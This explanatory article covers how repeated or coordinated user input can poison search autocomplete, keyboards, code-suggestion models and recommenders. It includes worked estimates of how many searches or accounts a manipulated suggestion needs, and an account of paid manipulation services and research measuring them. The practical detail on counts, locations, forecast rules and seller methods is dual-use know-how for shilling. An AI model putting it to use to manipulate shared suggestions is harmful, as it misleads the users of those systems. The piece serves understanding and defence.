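# Data poisoning of text-suggestion and recommendation systems through repeated user input

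## How suggestion systems learn from what people type

A text-suggestion system is software that proposes words, queries, code or replies while a person types. The best-known kind is search autocomplete, the list that drops down from a search box. Google engineer Kevin Gibbs developed an early version, Google Suggest, in 2004. Phone keyboards suggest the next word and correct misspellings. Code editors such as Cursor, and in-editor tools such as GitHub Copilot, propose the next lines of a program. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write whole replies. Recommender systems choose the products a shop displays or the video a site plays next. They mostly suggest items rather than text but learn in much the same way, from what people click, watch, buy and rate.

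All of these products learn from what their users do. This is a large part of why the suggestions are useful, but it also means that people can change the suggestions by typing or clicking with that aim. Suppose the owner of the Harbour Café, in a small town called Millbrook, wants more customers. When someone types "best coffee in Millbrook" into a search box, the owner would like the list underneath to include "best coffee in Millbrook Harbour Café". The text already typed is called the prefix, and the longer query is one of its possible completions. The owner has no connection to the search company, but they can search for the longer phrase as often as they like and ask their friends to do the same.

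### The shared loop

The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides a recommender's operation into three stages. In collection, the operator records what users do. In learning, it fits a model to those records to predict how likely a user is to take up a given item. In serving, it shows users the results, which influence what they do next, and the operator records that too. The other products use the same loop. For text suggestions, the loop is clearer when divided into more steps. The operator collects input, combines it, filters it, ranks what remains and shows the top few candidates.

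Search autocomplete systems learn from the query log, the stored record of past searches. According to *Efficient Neural Query Auto Completion* (2020), most methods first generate candidates, usually from statistics of the log, and then rank them. The ranking can use signals such as popularity, timing, clicks and the user's own history. Google describes a similar process, in which its systems start from common and trending queries that match the prefix and also consider the searcher's language and location, so "driving test" brings up different completions in California and Ontario. Automated filters hold back predictions that break the company's rules, and staff remove some of those that the filters miss. A system may also have an entry threshold, a count or score that a candidate must pass before anyone sees it.

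Suppose the café's name has made it onto the list of suggestions. A visitor to Millbrook types "best coffee in Mill", notices the name and taps it, perhaps without having had any café in mind. That tap is a real person's search, and the system can log it with all the others. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* describes this as a self-reinforcing pattern. It appeals to manipulators because organic use (input from people who are not part of a coordinated effort) could then sustain a suggestion that began with a few friends. The suggestion's persistence is how long it would remain on the list after the friends stop, and this varies a good deal with where the input went.

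### Four places where input can be stored

The simplest way to store what people type is a table of counts. *Efficient and Effective Query Auto-Completion* (2020), which describes the system behind eBay's search box, treats the task as finding the highest-scoring completions among past queries, usually several million, where the score depends on how often people entered each one. Suppose the table for Millbrook contains "best coffee in Millbrook open Sunday" 90 times and the Harbour Café version 12 times, so the Sunday query comes first. If the owner and friends add 100 searches, and the table counts every one, the café moves to the top. Google says its feature does more than display the most common queries, so nobody outside the company could do this calculation for Google.

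A change in shared counts affects everyone who types the prefix, or only people in the same region or language if the system keeps separate counts for each. It takes effect when the operator next updates the table. Google can show a trending prediction just after a team wins a big game, even if that query is not normally the most common. Some of its data must therefore update quickly, probably within hours or days, though Google's explanations don't include a specific time.

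Recommenders often keep a graph, a network in which a link joins two items that the same people viewed, bought or played. The more people who do both, the stronger the link. On a travel site, visitors who look at Millbrook's lighthouse museum and then at the Harbour Café strengthen the link between those two pages, and the site may start to show the café to other people reading about the museum. People who never typed the word "coffee" can therefore see the café, but only if they view an item linked to it, and only after the site has recalculated its links. A site may recalculate them continuously or overnight.

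A trained model's output depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts slightly, over and over, to make some outputs more likely. If enough people type "see you at the Harbour Café", a keyboard's model may come to offer "Harbour" after "see you at the", but the model has no row or link for the café, and no single weight holds that fact. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses such models for features including next-word prediction and autocorrection, according to Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*. One of Gboard's training methods is federated learning. The phone sends Google training results but not the text itself, and Google combines them with results from other phones, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*. This training happens only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use.

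Everyone who receives the updated model receives the change, but the wait varies widely between products. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers of language models train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, and release a new model every few months. Their company, Cursor, needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated version of its Tab model and collect the data for the next training step. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its training rewards suggestions that users accept and penalises those they reject. In March 2026, Cursor reported a cycle of about five hours for the model behind its coding agent. A programmer who accepts or rejects suggestions while building the café's website in the morning may contribute to a model that other programmers are using by the afternoon.

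Accepts and rejects are one form of preference feedback, as are thumbs up and thumbs down. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained on such feedback from its individual Copilot plans unless the user opts out, along with the code around the cursor and the suggestions that users accept or modify. The change, described in GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), excludes business accounts. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT also improves through further training on conversations unless the user opts out, but if a user who has opted out rates a reply, the entire conversation may still be used for training. When a user rates a reply from Anthropic's model, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. A manipulator can therefore submit a lot of text with a single click. GitHub's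 and OpenAI's explanations do not state how long such material takes to reach a released model.

Finally, the system can keep input in one person's history or memory. Google's autocomplete uses a person's past searches unless they turn off search personalization. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, saved details during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in April 2025, that also draws on many past chats without being asked. If the owner of the Harbour Café talks about it with ChatGPT every day, ChatGPT may suggest it when the owner asks where to meet a friend, but its replies to other people won't change. A saved memory can have this effect in the very next chat.

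One piece of input can enter several of these stores. A Google search can count towards the shared predictions and also enter the searcher's own history. ChatGPT may use a chat for memory, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that on personal accounts the company may train on chats and remembered information while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. This overlap makes results easy to misread. If the owner searches for the café thirty times at home and then sees it among the suggestions, the most likely explanation is the owner's own history. The owner could learn anything about what the rest of Millbrook sees only by checking from an account and device without that history.

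### What counts as data poisoning

Data poisoning means supplying input to a system that learns from it, so that the system later gives outputs the supplier wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it more narrowly as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The wider definition also covers a table of counts, which isn't trained in the strict sense but is built from the query log much as a model is built from training data.

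Whether repeated searches count as poisoning depends partly on their purpose, even though the log entries may look identical. If the Harbour Café wins a national prize and half the town looks it up, the new suggestion comes from organic use and is not poisoning. It would be a manipulated suggestion if thirty friends had agreed to run the same search. Their searches would be coordinated input, which is the same or similar input sent many times, by one party or by many acting together.

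The purpose need not be commercial. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Leverage* that the public could withhold or manipulate its data to pressure technology companies, for instance over privacy, and they count data poisoning among the means. They also discuss "shilling", which is lying to a recommender so that it favours certain products. What the café's owner is doing is closer to shilling than to protest. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) distinguish targeted attacks, which change a system's behaviour for particular inputs, from untargeted attacks, which damage its behaviour in general. The owner wants a targeted effect, because a search box that had stopped working would bring the café no customers.

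A prompt that affects only one reply differs from data poisoning. The owner of the Harbour Café can tell an assistant to recommend only that café, and it may do so, but the next person who asks gets an ordinary answer. Vassilev and colleagues call the ability to submit such prompts query access and list it separately from control over training data. A prompt can have a lasting effect if the assistant saves part of the conversation to memory, which can affect that person's later replies, or if the developer trains on the conversation, which can affect other people's replies. The same prompt can therefore have a lasting effect in a regular ChatGPT chat but not in a Temporary Chat, which doesn't update memory and isn't used for training.

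The owner might also seek a similar result by publishing several fake guides to Millbrook that all put the café first. When an assistant looks up such a page to answer a question, the page doesn't train the assistant, and the effect ends when the assistant no longer finds it. Vassilev and colleagues call the ability to alter this kind of material resource control. If a developer instead copies the pages into a training set, that is data poisoning, but the manipulator has acted as a publisher and not as a user. Goldblum and colleagues call this passive manipulation, since the outsider puts data on the web and waits for someone to collect it. Active manipulation means sending input straight to a system that gathers it, such as a chatbot or a spam filter, and it includes repeated searching. However, Google says that some of its predictions of single words and phrases draw on word patterns from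 across the web as well as on real searches, so published pages may have some influence on autocomplete too.

### The manipulator as an ordinary user

In security research, a threat model describes what an attacker can do and what the attacker knows. The café's owner can type, click, accept, reject and rate, like any other customer of the product. They can repeat these actions, recruit other people to join in, and open fake accounts, which are accounts or devices that a manipulator controls but the system counts as separate people. They can also check afterwards whether the suggestions have changed. They cannot edit the query log, rewrite the ranking code, change a model's weights directly or switch off the filters, and they do not know the entry threshold. In the terms used by Vassilev and colleagues, the owner has query access and control over a small part of the training data, and works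 in a "black-box" setting, with little or no knowledge of how the system works inside.

Many laboratory attacks assume more knowledge or control than an ordinary user has. In a white-box attack, the researcher knows all the training data and the full model, which is a sensible way to test the worst case. Vincent and colleagues note that choosing false data with sophisticated methods can be much more effective than crude approaches, such as giving random or average ratings to many items. Success under those conditions is weak evidence about what a café owner could do. Research on federated learning needs similar care because, as Goldblum and colleagues point out, a participant can control both the data on a device and the updates it sends to the central server. Someone who only types on a phone keyboard controls just the typing.

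Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. The exceptions they list are systems that kept updating on whatever the public sent them. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down in less than a day after users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mis-train Gmail's spam filter. Many suggestion systems also update on public input by design, so the café's owner can easily submit input, and the main difficulty is competing with organic use. The poisoned share, the fraction of the data that comes from the manipulator, can differ widely for the same number of inputs. A hundred searches might be most of what the log holds for "best coffee in Millbrook" and next to nothing for "best coffee in London".

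## How repeated searches change an autocomplete list

### Most-popular completion

In the Millbrook example, a hundred searches moved the café to the top because the system ranked queries by count alone. Real systems usually do more, but many start from this method. *Context-Sensitive Query Auto-Completion* (Bar-Yossef and Kraus, 2011) calls it MostPopularCompletion and describes it as the standard algorithm for autocomplete.

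The operator first builds a database of queries. A major search engine takes the most frequent ones from its query log, while a small one with too little traffic uses prominent phrases from the documents it searches. When someone types a prefix, the system fills the list with the matching queries that have the highest counts. When Bar-Yossef and Kraus typed "am" into Bing, it suggested "amazon" and "american express", the most popular queries starting with those letters.

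If people have searched for a query f times, and for all queries with the same prefix F times, then f/F estimates the probability that the next person who types the prefix wants that query. This estimate is reliable only if future searchers want the same things as past ones. If thirty friends agree to search for a café, their searches raise its estimate even though they don't show what a stranger wants. Because f counts searches rather than people, the café's owner could have the same effect by searching thirty times alone.

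A query has a single count but competes under many prefixes. "Best coffee in Millbrook Harbour Café" is a candidate after someone types "b", "best coffee" or "best coffee in Millbrook H". After "b" it competes with every popular query that starts with that letter, but after "best coffee in Millbrook H" it may have no competitors. As its count rises, it therefore appears first to people who have typed most of it, and only later to people who have typed less. A café owner who checks by typing nearly the whole phrase may see a suggestion that hardly any customers will ever see.

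### Recent searches and forecasts

Search counts that cover a long period change slowly. Whiting (2015), in *Temporal Dynamics in Information Retrieval*, which builds on 2014 work with Joemon Jose, gives the example of a query that people type 1,000 times every day. If the system counts searches over the past 30 days, a query that became popular today needs 30,000 searches to overtake it, but with a two-day window it needs only 2,000. Whiting tested windows of 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28 days and found that short ones often gave worse suggestions for rare prefixes, because they left too few searches to rank by. So an operator that uses one window for every prefix has a reason not to make it very short.

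Whiting also proposed keeping the last N searches for each prefix, however old, and ranking suggestions by how often each appears among them. Suppose N is 200 and the tenth suggestion accounts for 6 of the 200 entries. A new query needs 7 entries to replace it, or 3.5% of the searches for that prefix. That takes about two additional searches a day if ordinary users make 50 with the prefix, and about 1,800 if they make 50,000. The required share is the same in both cases, so the number of poisoned searches needed grows with the prefix's traffic.

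The method includes a "flood limit", a maximum number of copies of one query in the queue. It is meant to stop a very popular query from crowding out all the others, and it applies no matter who typed the copies. A limit of 20 would stop the café's name from filling the queue but would not keep it off the list, because 7 copies are enough to put it there.

Other systems rank by a forecast of demand. Shokouhi and Radinsky (2012) point out that "halloween" may be the right suggestion after "ha" in October, while "harry potter" may be better in other months. They forecast each query's frequency from past daily counts, using a sample of 846,000 queries over four and a half years. At the Russian search engine Yandex, Strizhevskaya, Baytin and colleagues (2012), in *Actualization of Query Suggestions using Query Logs*, compared several forecasting methods on the full stream of searches, using 30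 days of data to predict the next day's ranking. The best was simple exponential smoothing, which updates its forecast every day:

forecast for tomorrow = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × the forecast made yesterday for today

The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to the latest day. Suppose λ is 0.5 and people in Millbrook search for "best coffee in Millbrook open Sunday" 40 times a day. The café's phrase has no searches until the café's friends search for it 100 times in one day. The next day's forecast is 40 for the Sunday query and 50 for the café's phrase, so the café's phrase ranks higher. With a plain 30-day average, the café's phrase would get only 3.3. Some methods also project the trend forward. With the same weight of 0.5 for the trend, two days of 100 searches each would produce a forecast of about 119 for the third day, which is more than the friends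 made on either day.

Strizhevskaya and colleagues fitted λ separately for each query, so a real system might react less strongly than this. Smoothing also brought only a modest benefit, scoring 0.890 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against 0.882 for the plain average. Every method had the most trouble with sudden bursts, which are hard to rank well even when they are genuine, and genuine bursts cannot be distinguished from coordinated ones by count.

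### What Google has disclosed

Google names the factors behind its autocomplete predictions, including common queries, trending interest and the searcher's own history, but gives no numbers for them. It has not published how many searches a query needs before it can appear, over what period it counts them, how it weighs a sudden rise against long-term popularity, or whether repeated searches from one account count more than once.

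Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, explain in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (2020) that search engines mostly keep their mechanisms hidden, partly so that adversaries cannot learn how to get around them. They nevertheless state that an outsider who coordinates enough searches can change the suggestions for a chosen prefix.

Search Engine Land's *How Google Instant's Autocomplete Suggestions Work*, from 2011, describes what Google called a "freshness layer", which let a query become a suggestion after a sudden spike in searches, even without long-term popularity. "Anna Paquin wedding" appeared this way shortly before the actress married. Google would not specify the time period, but people had seen suggestions appear within hours of a trend taking off. Google also said that a less popular query could rank above a more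 popular one if it seemed more relevant, and that it merged some variants, so that searches for "LadyGaga" counted towards "Lady Gaga". Search Engine Land also reports that people paid to run searches had made suggestions appear, so repetition worked at least sometimes.

The freshness layer did not always move the most popular query to the top. On September 23, 2013, during the terrorist attack on the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, Whiting typed "k" into Google and got four suggestions. "Kenya" ranked very low among them, although it was by far the most popular of the four at the time in Google's own trend data. If a major news event could not push a query to the top for a one-letter prefix within days, a few hundred coordinated searches could not have done so either. Both accounts are more than ten years old, and Google may well have changed its method since.

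### What a place in the list costs

In an invented example, an autocomplete system lists ten suggestions, ranked by their searches over the past week. For one rare prefix, the tenth suggestion has 400 searches a week. A new query that nobody else types needs 401 to replace it. If the system counts every search, one person could make them all by searching 57 or 58 times a day.

If the system counts each account at most once a day for a given query, one account can add only seven searches a week. The new query then needs 58 accounts that each search every day, because 57 would add only 399 searches. For a busy prefix whose tenth suggestion has 400,000 searches a week, a new query would need about 57,000 accounts.

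| What the system counts | Rare prefix, tenth place at 400 a week | Busy prefix, tenth place at 400,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Every search | 401 searches | 400,001 searches |
| Each account once a day | 58 accounts, searching daily | 57,143 accounts, searching daily |
| Each account once a week | 401 accounts | 400,001 accounts |

The calculation assumes that the existing suggestion keeps its full count of 400 searches under the stricter rules. If some of those searches were repeats by the same person on the same day, its count would fall too, and fewer than 58 accounts might be enough.

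When a system counts distinct users, a manipulator needs more accounts rather than more time. This stops one person from changing the list by repeating a search, but it does much less against a group of real people. A popular café could probably find 58 regulars willing to help. A manipulator without enough helpers would need fake accounts, and tens of thousands of them for the busy prefix.

A suggestion in tenth place may attract few clicks. During one week at Yandex, Strizhevskaya and colleagues found that 51% of clicks on suggestions went to the first place, 21% to the second and 10% to the third. The other seven shared about 18%, or roughly 2.5% each on average. A manipulator who wants people to tap the suggestion therefore has to exceed the search count of the first or second query, which can be far higher than that of the tenth.

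### Where a few searches are enough

A new query has to exceed the tenth suggestion's count only if the list is full. If fewer than ten queries match the prefix, it only has to pass the operator's minimum. The Yandex forecasts covered every query that had appeared more than 10 times in 30 days, so a query needed only 11 searches in that period to become a candidate in that experiment.

Autocomplete lists often have empty slots. Strizhevskaya and colleagues took every possible prefix of about 10.8 million queries. Of the resulting 83.8 million prefixes, only 5.1 million (6%) had enough completions to compare a top three. Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, found a similar pattern in searches that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The log supplied an average of ten completions after one typed character, about eight after one word, 4.4 after two words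 and three after five words. Hazen and colleagues connect this shortage of competing queries with "data voids", topics that few people have searched for and that reputable sources do not cover.

Few people type most of these prefixes, so a suggestion that is easy to plant often has a small audience. That audience can still be useful to a manipulator when the prefix is part of the name of a person or business. Hardly anyone types "Harbour Café Millb", but those who do are probably thinking of going there, and a rival could reach them with a suggestion such as "Harbour Café Millbrook food poisoning".

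Suggestions for a common prefix can be as easy to influence as those for a rare one if the system takes location into account. In 2011, Search Engine Land got the suggestion "coupons for knotts scary farm", an event at a Californian amusement park, when searching from nearby Orange County. With the location set to Des Moines, Iowa, it got "coupons for best buy" instead. Suppose the tenth suggestion for "best coffee" has 400,000 searches a week across a country of 1,000 equally sized towns. If the system keeps a separate count for each town, about 400 of those searches are in Millbrook. The owner would then need only as many searches as for the rare prefix, provided that the system places them in Millbrook, and would not need to influence suggestions in the other 999 towns. Suggestions in languages with few speakers should be easier to influence for the same reason.

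If the ranker favours sudden rises, an attacker needs even fewer searches. A suggestion with 400 searches a week gets about 57 a day. Under exponential smoothing with λ at 0.5, 115 searches on a single day would be enough to overtake it, compared with 401 under the weekly count.

An operator can also complete long phrases without the query log. Hiemstra built completions from anchor text, the clickable words in web links, and kept phrases that occurred at least 15 times. The test measured how near the top of the list the searcher's actual query appeared, with 1 meaning always first. After two typed words, anchor text scored 0.415 and the log 0.354, although the log did better for shorter prefixes. Repeated searches don't affect such a system, but Hiemstra acknowledges that people can manipulate links too.

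### Rankers that learn from clicks

Many newer systems use counts to choose candidates and a trained model to rank them. *Synthetic Prefixes to Mitigate Bias in Real-Time Neural Query Autocomplete* (Rajan, Verma and Liu, 2025) describes such a system at the American retailer Walmart. The system fetches the 50 most popular queries that match the prefix, allowing for one typing error, and a small neural network reorders them. Besides predicted popularity, the network uses features such as the time of year, the length of the query, the shopper's device, and whether the suggestion belongs to the same department as the shopper's previous search. Repeated searches can move a query into the top 50, which is easier than reaching the top ten, but they don't change most of the other features.

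The network learns from logged choices, treating the suggestion a shopper clicked as the right answer and the others on display as wrong ones. Shoppers click more on suggestions near the top, so this training favours suggestions that the system already ranked highly and puts new queries at a disadvantage. To reduce this bias, Rajan and colleagues added searches that shoppers had typed without using autocomplete to the training data. They cut each search short at a plausible point to make an artificial prefix and treated the full query as the right answer. A query that shoppers typed several times this way can produce several training examples.

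Repeated typing of a phrase can therefore enter the training data even if the system has never suggested it, but the effect there is probably slight. The network does not take the words of a query as input, so it cannot learn that "Harbour Café" is a good suggestion. It can learn only general patterns, such as how much popularity should count on a phone, and a few hundred searches would hardly change those in a dataset of 12 million events. A manipulator is still more likely to succeed by raising the phrase's popularity score.

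Some shops also use what happens after the search. *OneSug* (Guo, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at the Chinese video and shopping platform Kuaishou that distinguishes six levels of behaviour. From highest to lowest, the levels are queries that led to an order, queries that led to a click on a product, queries that users only clicked, queries displayed but not clicked, queries retrieved but not displayed, and random queries. A campaign in which people search and then leave would produce only weak evidence in favour of a phrase, and producing the strongest evidence would require them to spend money on purchases.

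### Suggestions that a model generates

OneSug also has no fixed list of candidates, and instead generates suggestions from the prefix, related queries, the user's past searches and a user profile. At the time of the paper, it had handled all of Kuaishou's shopping searches for over a month. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) describes an earlier step in this direction, a method that collects popular query endings and attaches them to rare prefixes. If enough searches ended in "Harbour Café", such a system might suggest "quiet place to read Harbour Café" even if nobody had ever typed it.

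Generation can also spread the influence of a repeated query in other ways. To interpret a short or ambiguous prefix, Guo and colleagues blend its numerical representation, in equal parts, with the average representation of queries that have occurred with it. The system then looks up more queries with similar representations and gives them to the model as reference material. A phrase that people repeat after one prefix could therefore affect suggestions for a related prefix that they never typed, though Guo and colleagues do not test this.

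*Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, describes a language model that writes the whole list of suggestions for an app search box. The system first retrieves frequent completions from past searches and matching apps from the catalogue. It puts these into the model's prompt with each query's frequency and conversion rate, the rate at which searches lead to actions such as downloads. Repeated searches can therefore still affect the prompt the model uses to write the list.

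Repeated searches no longer guarantee a phrase a place in the list. In training, the model earns a higher reward for lists that are relevant, safe and varied, and whose suggestions lead to real search results. A phrase with 401 searches that repeats another suggestion or matches no app could therefore lose its place to one with 50. The model also fills many of the gaps that make rare prefixes vulnerable. Apple's older ranker, which took its candidates from the logs, had at least one suggestion for 84.6% of requests in the test, while versions of the new system had at least one for 93% to 94%. This makes a manipulated phrase less likely to enter an empty list, although generated suggestions have no search counts for it to beat.

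The retrieved material usually supports the model's suggestions. Yuan and colleagues checked this with another language model, which found at least one unsupported suggestion in 9.4% of lists from the large version of the generator and 15.9% of lists from the small version. The large version prepares lists for common prefixes in advance, so new searches cannot change them until Apple prepares them again. The small version generates lists on request for rare and newly trending prefixes, so a change in the logged counts could affect those lists sooner.

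Past behaviour also affects the lists through the training reward, which includes how often a query led to actions such as downloads. Yuan and colleagues measured how often the new lists beat the older ranker's on expected engagement. Adding the engagement component to the reward raised the small model's win rate from −6% to +16%, where a negative rate presumably means more losses than wins. Human raters who compared whole lists still preferred the new system to the old one, but their average preference fell from 0.69 to 0.40, on a scale where 2 meant a strong preference. The engagement data evidently moved the lists away from what the raters liked best. Downloads arranged by a manipulator might have a similar effect, but arranging them would take more effort than repeating searches.

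Search companies are making similar changes in conversational search, where the suggestions are follow-up questions. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) describes a system, tested at the Chinese search company Baidu, that trains a language model to write queries people are likely to click. The system also retrieves queries that occurred together in past searches, if the logs contain any. When nobody has searched for a subject before, the model has to rely on its training. A small group that searches for the subject first could supply most of the history the system retrieves.

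## The trade in manipulated search suggestions

Someone who can't recruit enough friends to change a suggestion can pay for the searches instead. *Game of Missuggestions* (Wang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) is probably the most detailed published account of this trade. The researchers contacted sellers, bought a suggestion from one of them, and collected suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo every day from February 9 to May 9, 2017. Their prices and counts are from that year, and search engines have had a long time to respond since.

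### Sellers, methods and prices

A client tells the seller which phrase to promote, which prefix it should appear under and how long the promotion should run. The seller then has paid searchers or software search for the phrase. Once it appears among the suggestions, other users can tap it and reach a results page where the client's website is prominent.

Wang and colleagues found tens of such services online and got prices from five. The last column of the table gives the time each seller needed.

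| Seller's country | Where the suggestion would appear | Price | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Google, Bing, Yahoo, Amazon and others | $370 a month | 1 to 3 months |
| United States | Google, Bing, Yahoo | $1,200 a month | 3 months |
| United States | Google, Bing, Yahoo | $2,500 in total | 3 months |
| China | Baidu, Sogou, 360 (search engines) | $1 to $20 a day | 1 month |
| China | Baidu, Sogou, 360, the shopping site Taobao and others | $2 to $12 a day | 3 to 15 days |

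Some sellers hired people in many places to search by hand, and could find people in a particular area for a client who wanted a local suggestion. One Chinese seller had its clients install software that searched for other clients' phrases, which earned them points to spend on promoting their own. Another seller, which covered 19 search and shopping platforms, supplied code for clients' websites that made visitors' browsers send searches in the background. Wang and colleagues found the code on about 10,000 websites.

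All of these methods send searches from many real devices, so counting each account only once a day would do little to stop them. Some of the devices belong to website visitors who don't know their browsers are running searches.

According to *Google Autosuggest Manipulation*, a post by the Canadian marketing agency Smartt, a business may buy manipulated suggestions to attach its name to a popular query, to push out a damaging suggestion such as its own name followed by "scam", or to attach a word like that to a competitor's name. Smartt came across a local company that "leased" keywords for a monthly fee that rose with the keyword's search volume.

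It is less clear that the average client makes money. Wang and colleagues obtained search volumes for about 190,000 of the suggestions they suspected, which averaged 584 searches a month each. They assumed that 71.3% of these searches led to a click on a result and that a click was worth $0.23:

584 searches × 0.713 × $0.23 ≈ $95 a month

That is about a quarter of the lowest American price. A client who paid $370 a month would need to earn about 89 cents a click to break even. A lender or a law firm might manage that easily, but a café might not. The benefit could be higher than estimated, because the estimate leaves out people who notice the name without tapping it. It could also be lower, because the search volumes may include searches that the sellers arranged.

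The only evidence of sellers' income is what Wang and colleagues call an anecdotal data point. Through their contact with one Chinese seller, they learned that it took in $569,000 a week for 465,000 manipulated suggestions and paid $54,000 of that to the people who carried out the work. This income works out to $1.22 per suggestion per week, which is hard to reconcile with the seller's lowest listed price of $2 a day unless most orders were very short or heavily discounted.

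### The purchased test

To test whether a seller could deliver, Wang and colleagues set up a website and ordered a Google suggestion for it from the American company that charged $370 a month. The company's paid searchers, spread across the United States, looked up the phrase, clicked through to the website and then clicked another link there. Within a month, the phrase ranked first in the autocomplete list.

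The website logged visitors who arrived from Google on 102 different hosts (roughly, separate internet connections) in 78 locations, using both computers and phones. It averaged 5.4 of these visits a day. If that rate held for 30 days, there were about 160 visits, or fewer than two per host. At the listed price, each visit would have cost a little over $2.

These are small numbers for first place. 5.4 visits a day is about 38 a week, while even tenth place took 401 searches a week in the invented example of a rare prefix. The phrase may have had hardly any competition, or Google may have given extra weight to its sudden rise. Wang and colleagues do not report the phrase or how often people typed its prefix, so readers cannot tell which explanation is correct.

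The test is good evidence that a small paid group could put a phrase at the top of a list of Google suggestions in 2017. It doesn't show how often sellers succeed, because it was a single order from one company. Wang and colleagues also did not track a similar phrase that nobody had paid for, so the paid phrase might have risen anyway, though this seems unlikely because it promoted a website they had just created.

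Wang and colleagues also could not determine from the test how many searches it takes to put a suggestion in first place. The website could not record paid searchers who never clicked through to it, and the researchers only assumed that most of the visitors worked for the seller. Estimating the number would require buying suggestions for prefixes with different amounts of traffic and varying the number of searchers. Wang and colleagues also do not report whether the suggestion remained after the paid searches ended.

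### Experiments with paid and volunteer crowds

Marketers had been openly trying to manipulate search suggestions for years. Brent Payne, a search marketer, paid people on an online marketplace for small tasks to search Google for chosen phrases. Search Engine Land reported in 2011 that the phrases appeared as suggestions until Google removed them. Google said it considered the practice spam.

Payne's own account is no longer online, so the details are second-hand. Smartt reports that Payne paid $100 for 2,000 searches. Wiideman's *Google Autocomplete Study Results*, an undated survey of search marketers' opinions, describes two attempts. The first used "brent payne seo", which people already searched for and Google already suggested, and the suggestion disappeared. The second used a new phrase, "brent payne manipulated this", and Google began suggesting it. Wiideman suspects that the unusual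 activity around the first phrase set off a spam check, but nobody outside Google could confirm this.

Volunteers produced a similar result. In *How Google's "Search Suggest" (Instant) Works* (randfish, 2012), Rand Fishkin of the marketing company SEOmoz recalled a test in which about 1,000 people around the world searched for "travel blog" followed by the name of a blog by Fishkin's wife. The phrase soon became a suggestion in areas where many of Fishkin's friends and followers had searched for it, which fits the other evidence that Google varies its suggestions by location. The test was meant to show whether the suggestion would also raise the blog's place in the search results, and apparently it did not.

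Fishkin also reported that when "SEOmoz" moved from third to first among the suggestions for "SEO", visits from people searching for the company's name rose sharply within a couple of days. The company had reached first place through its growing reputation, not a campaign, but a client who buys a suggestion is presumably hoping for the same increase.

In another undated experiment, the Australian search marketer Dan Petrovic paid 1,500 workers from the marketplace Payne had used. They searched for a commercially valuable term, then for the same term with the name of a test site added, and clicked on the site, but Google's suggestions did not change. On what Petrovic calls a typical day, the site received about 515 clicks for the test query, nearly a hundred times the daily visits in the purchased test.

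Nobody has tested why the two results differ. More than half of Petrovic's clicks came from India and most of the others from the United States, so the searches may have been spread too thinly to change the list in any one place. A valuable term also has strong competitors. Google may have recognised the searches as coordinated and ignored them, or may have changed its method between the two experiments. Petrovic thought a longer test with more workers was worth trying but would be expensive.

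These cases cannot be combined into a success rate, because marketers choose which experiments to publish and have more reason to publish one that gets a phrase into Google's suggestions than one that fails.

### How many suggestions looked manipulated

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure how common manipulated suggestions were. They started with about a million popular search phrases, plus 386 gambling terms and 514 terms from drug lists. They collected the suggestions for each phrase, then looked up those suggestions in turn. This produced 114 million pairs, each made up of the typed text and one suggestion. A detector built for the study flagged pairs in which the suggestion fitted poorly with the typed text and with its search results.

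It flagged 0.48% of Google's suggestions (324,610 out of 67 million), 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's. The proportion of prefixes with at least one flagged suggestion was higher, at 1.9% on average, because each prefix can have several suggestions.

Only a minority of the flagged suggestions were in the first three places of their lists: 16.6% on Google, 14.2% on Bing and 29.1% on Yahoo. At Yandex, the first three places received about 82% of clicks on suggestions. If people used Google's list similarly, most of the flagged suggestions there attracted few clicks.

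Each pair counts once in the 0.48% figure, whether ten people saw it or a million did, so the figure doesn't measure how likely a person using Google was to see a manipulated suggestion. The starting phrases also came from a list of keywords for which advertisers pay high prices. Manipulators have the most to gain from these keywords, so the rate across all searches was probably lower.

Wang and colleagues give two totals for the flagged cases, about 383,000 and about 460,000. The larger number seems to count pairs of a prefix and a suggestion, and the smaller one may count distinct suggestions. A fifth of the flagged suggestions appeared under more than one prefix, and one advertisement for a web-hosting company appeared under 123 different prefixes. This would explain the difference, but they do not say so.

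Whichever total is right, these cases are suspected, not proven. The researchers checked 1,000 flagged pairs by hand and judged 95.4% of them to be manipulated, but they had no query logs and could not see who had made the searches. They relied on signs such as a little-known product, or search results that did not match what the searcher seemed to want, and the detector looked for much the same signs. Their strongest examples were 150 suggestions that sellers had posted online to advertise their work.

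Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the flagged cases are difficult to verify. They estimate that about 95% of these cases combine the words the user typed with an unpopular product. Many manipulated suggestions fit this pattern, but so do genuine searches for a small business with loyal customers. If enough people in Millbrook really searched for "best coffee in Millbrook Harbour Café", the detector might still flag the phrase.

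Some flagged suggestions may also have appeared because of web pages rather than repeated searches. Wang and colleagues linked 5.6% of the flagged suggestions to 2,928 hacked websites that contained promoted phrases, and 9% to 120,000 spam pages. Google bases some of its predictions on word patterns across the web, so these pages may have contributed. Nobody has measured how much of the effect came from searches alone.

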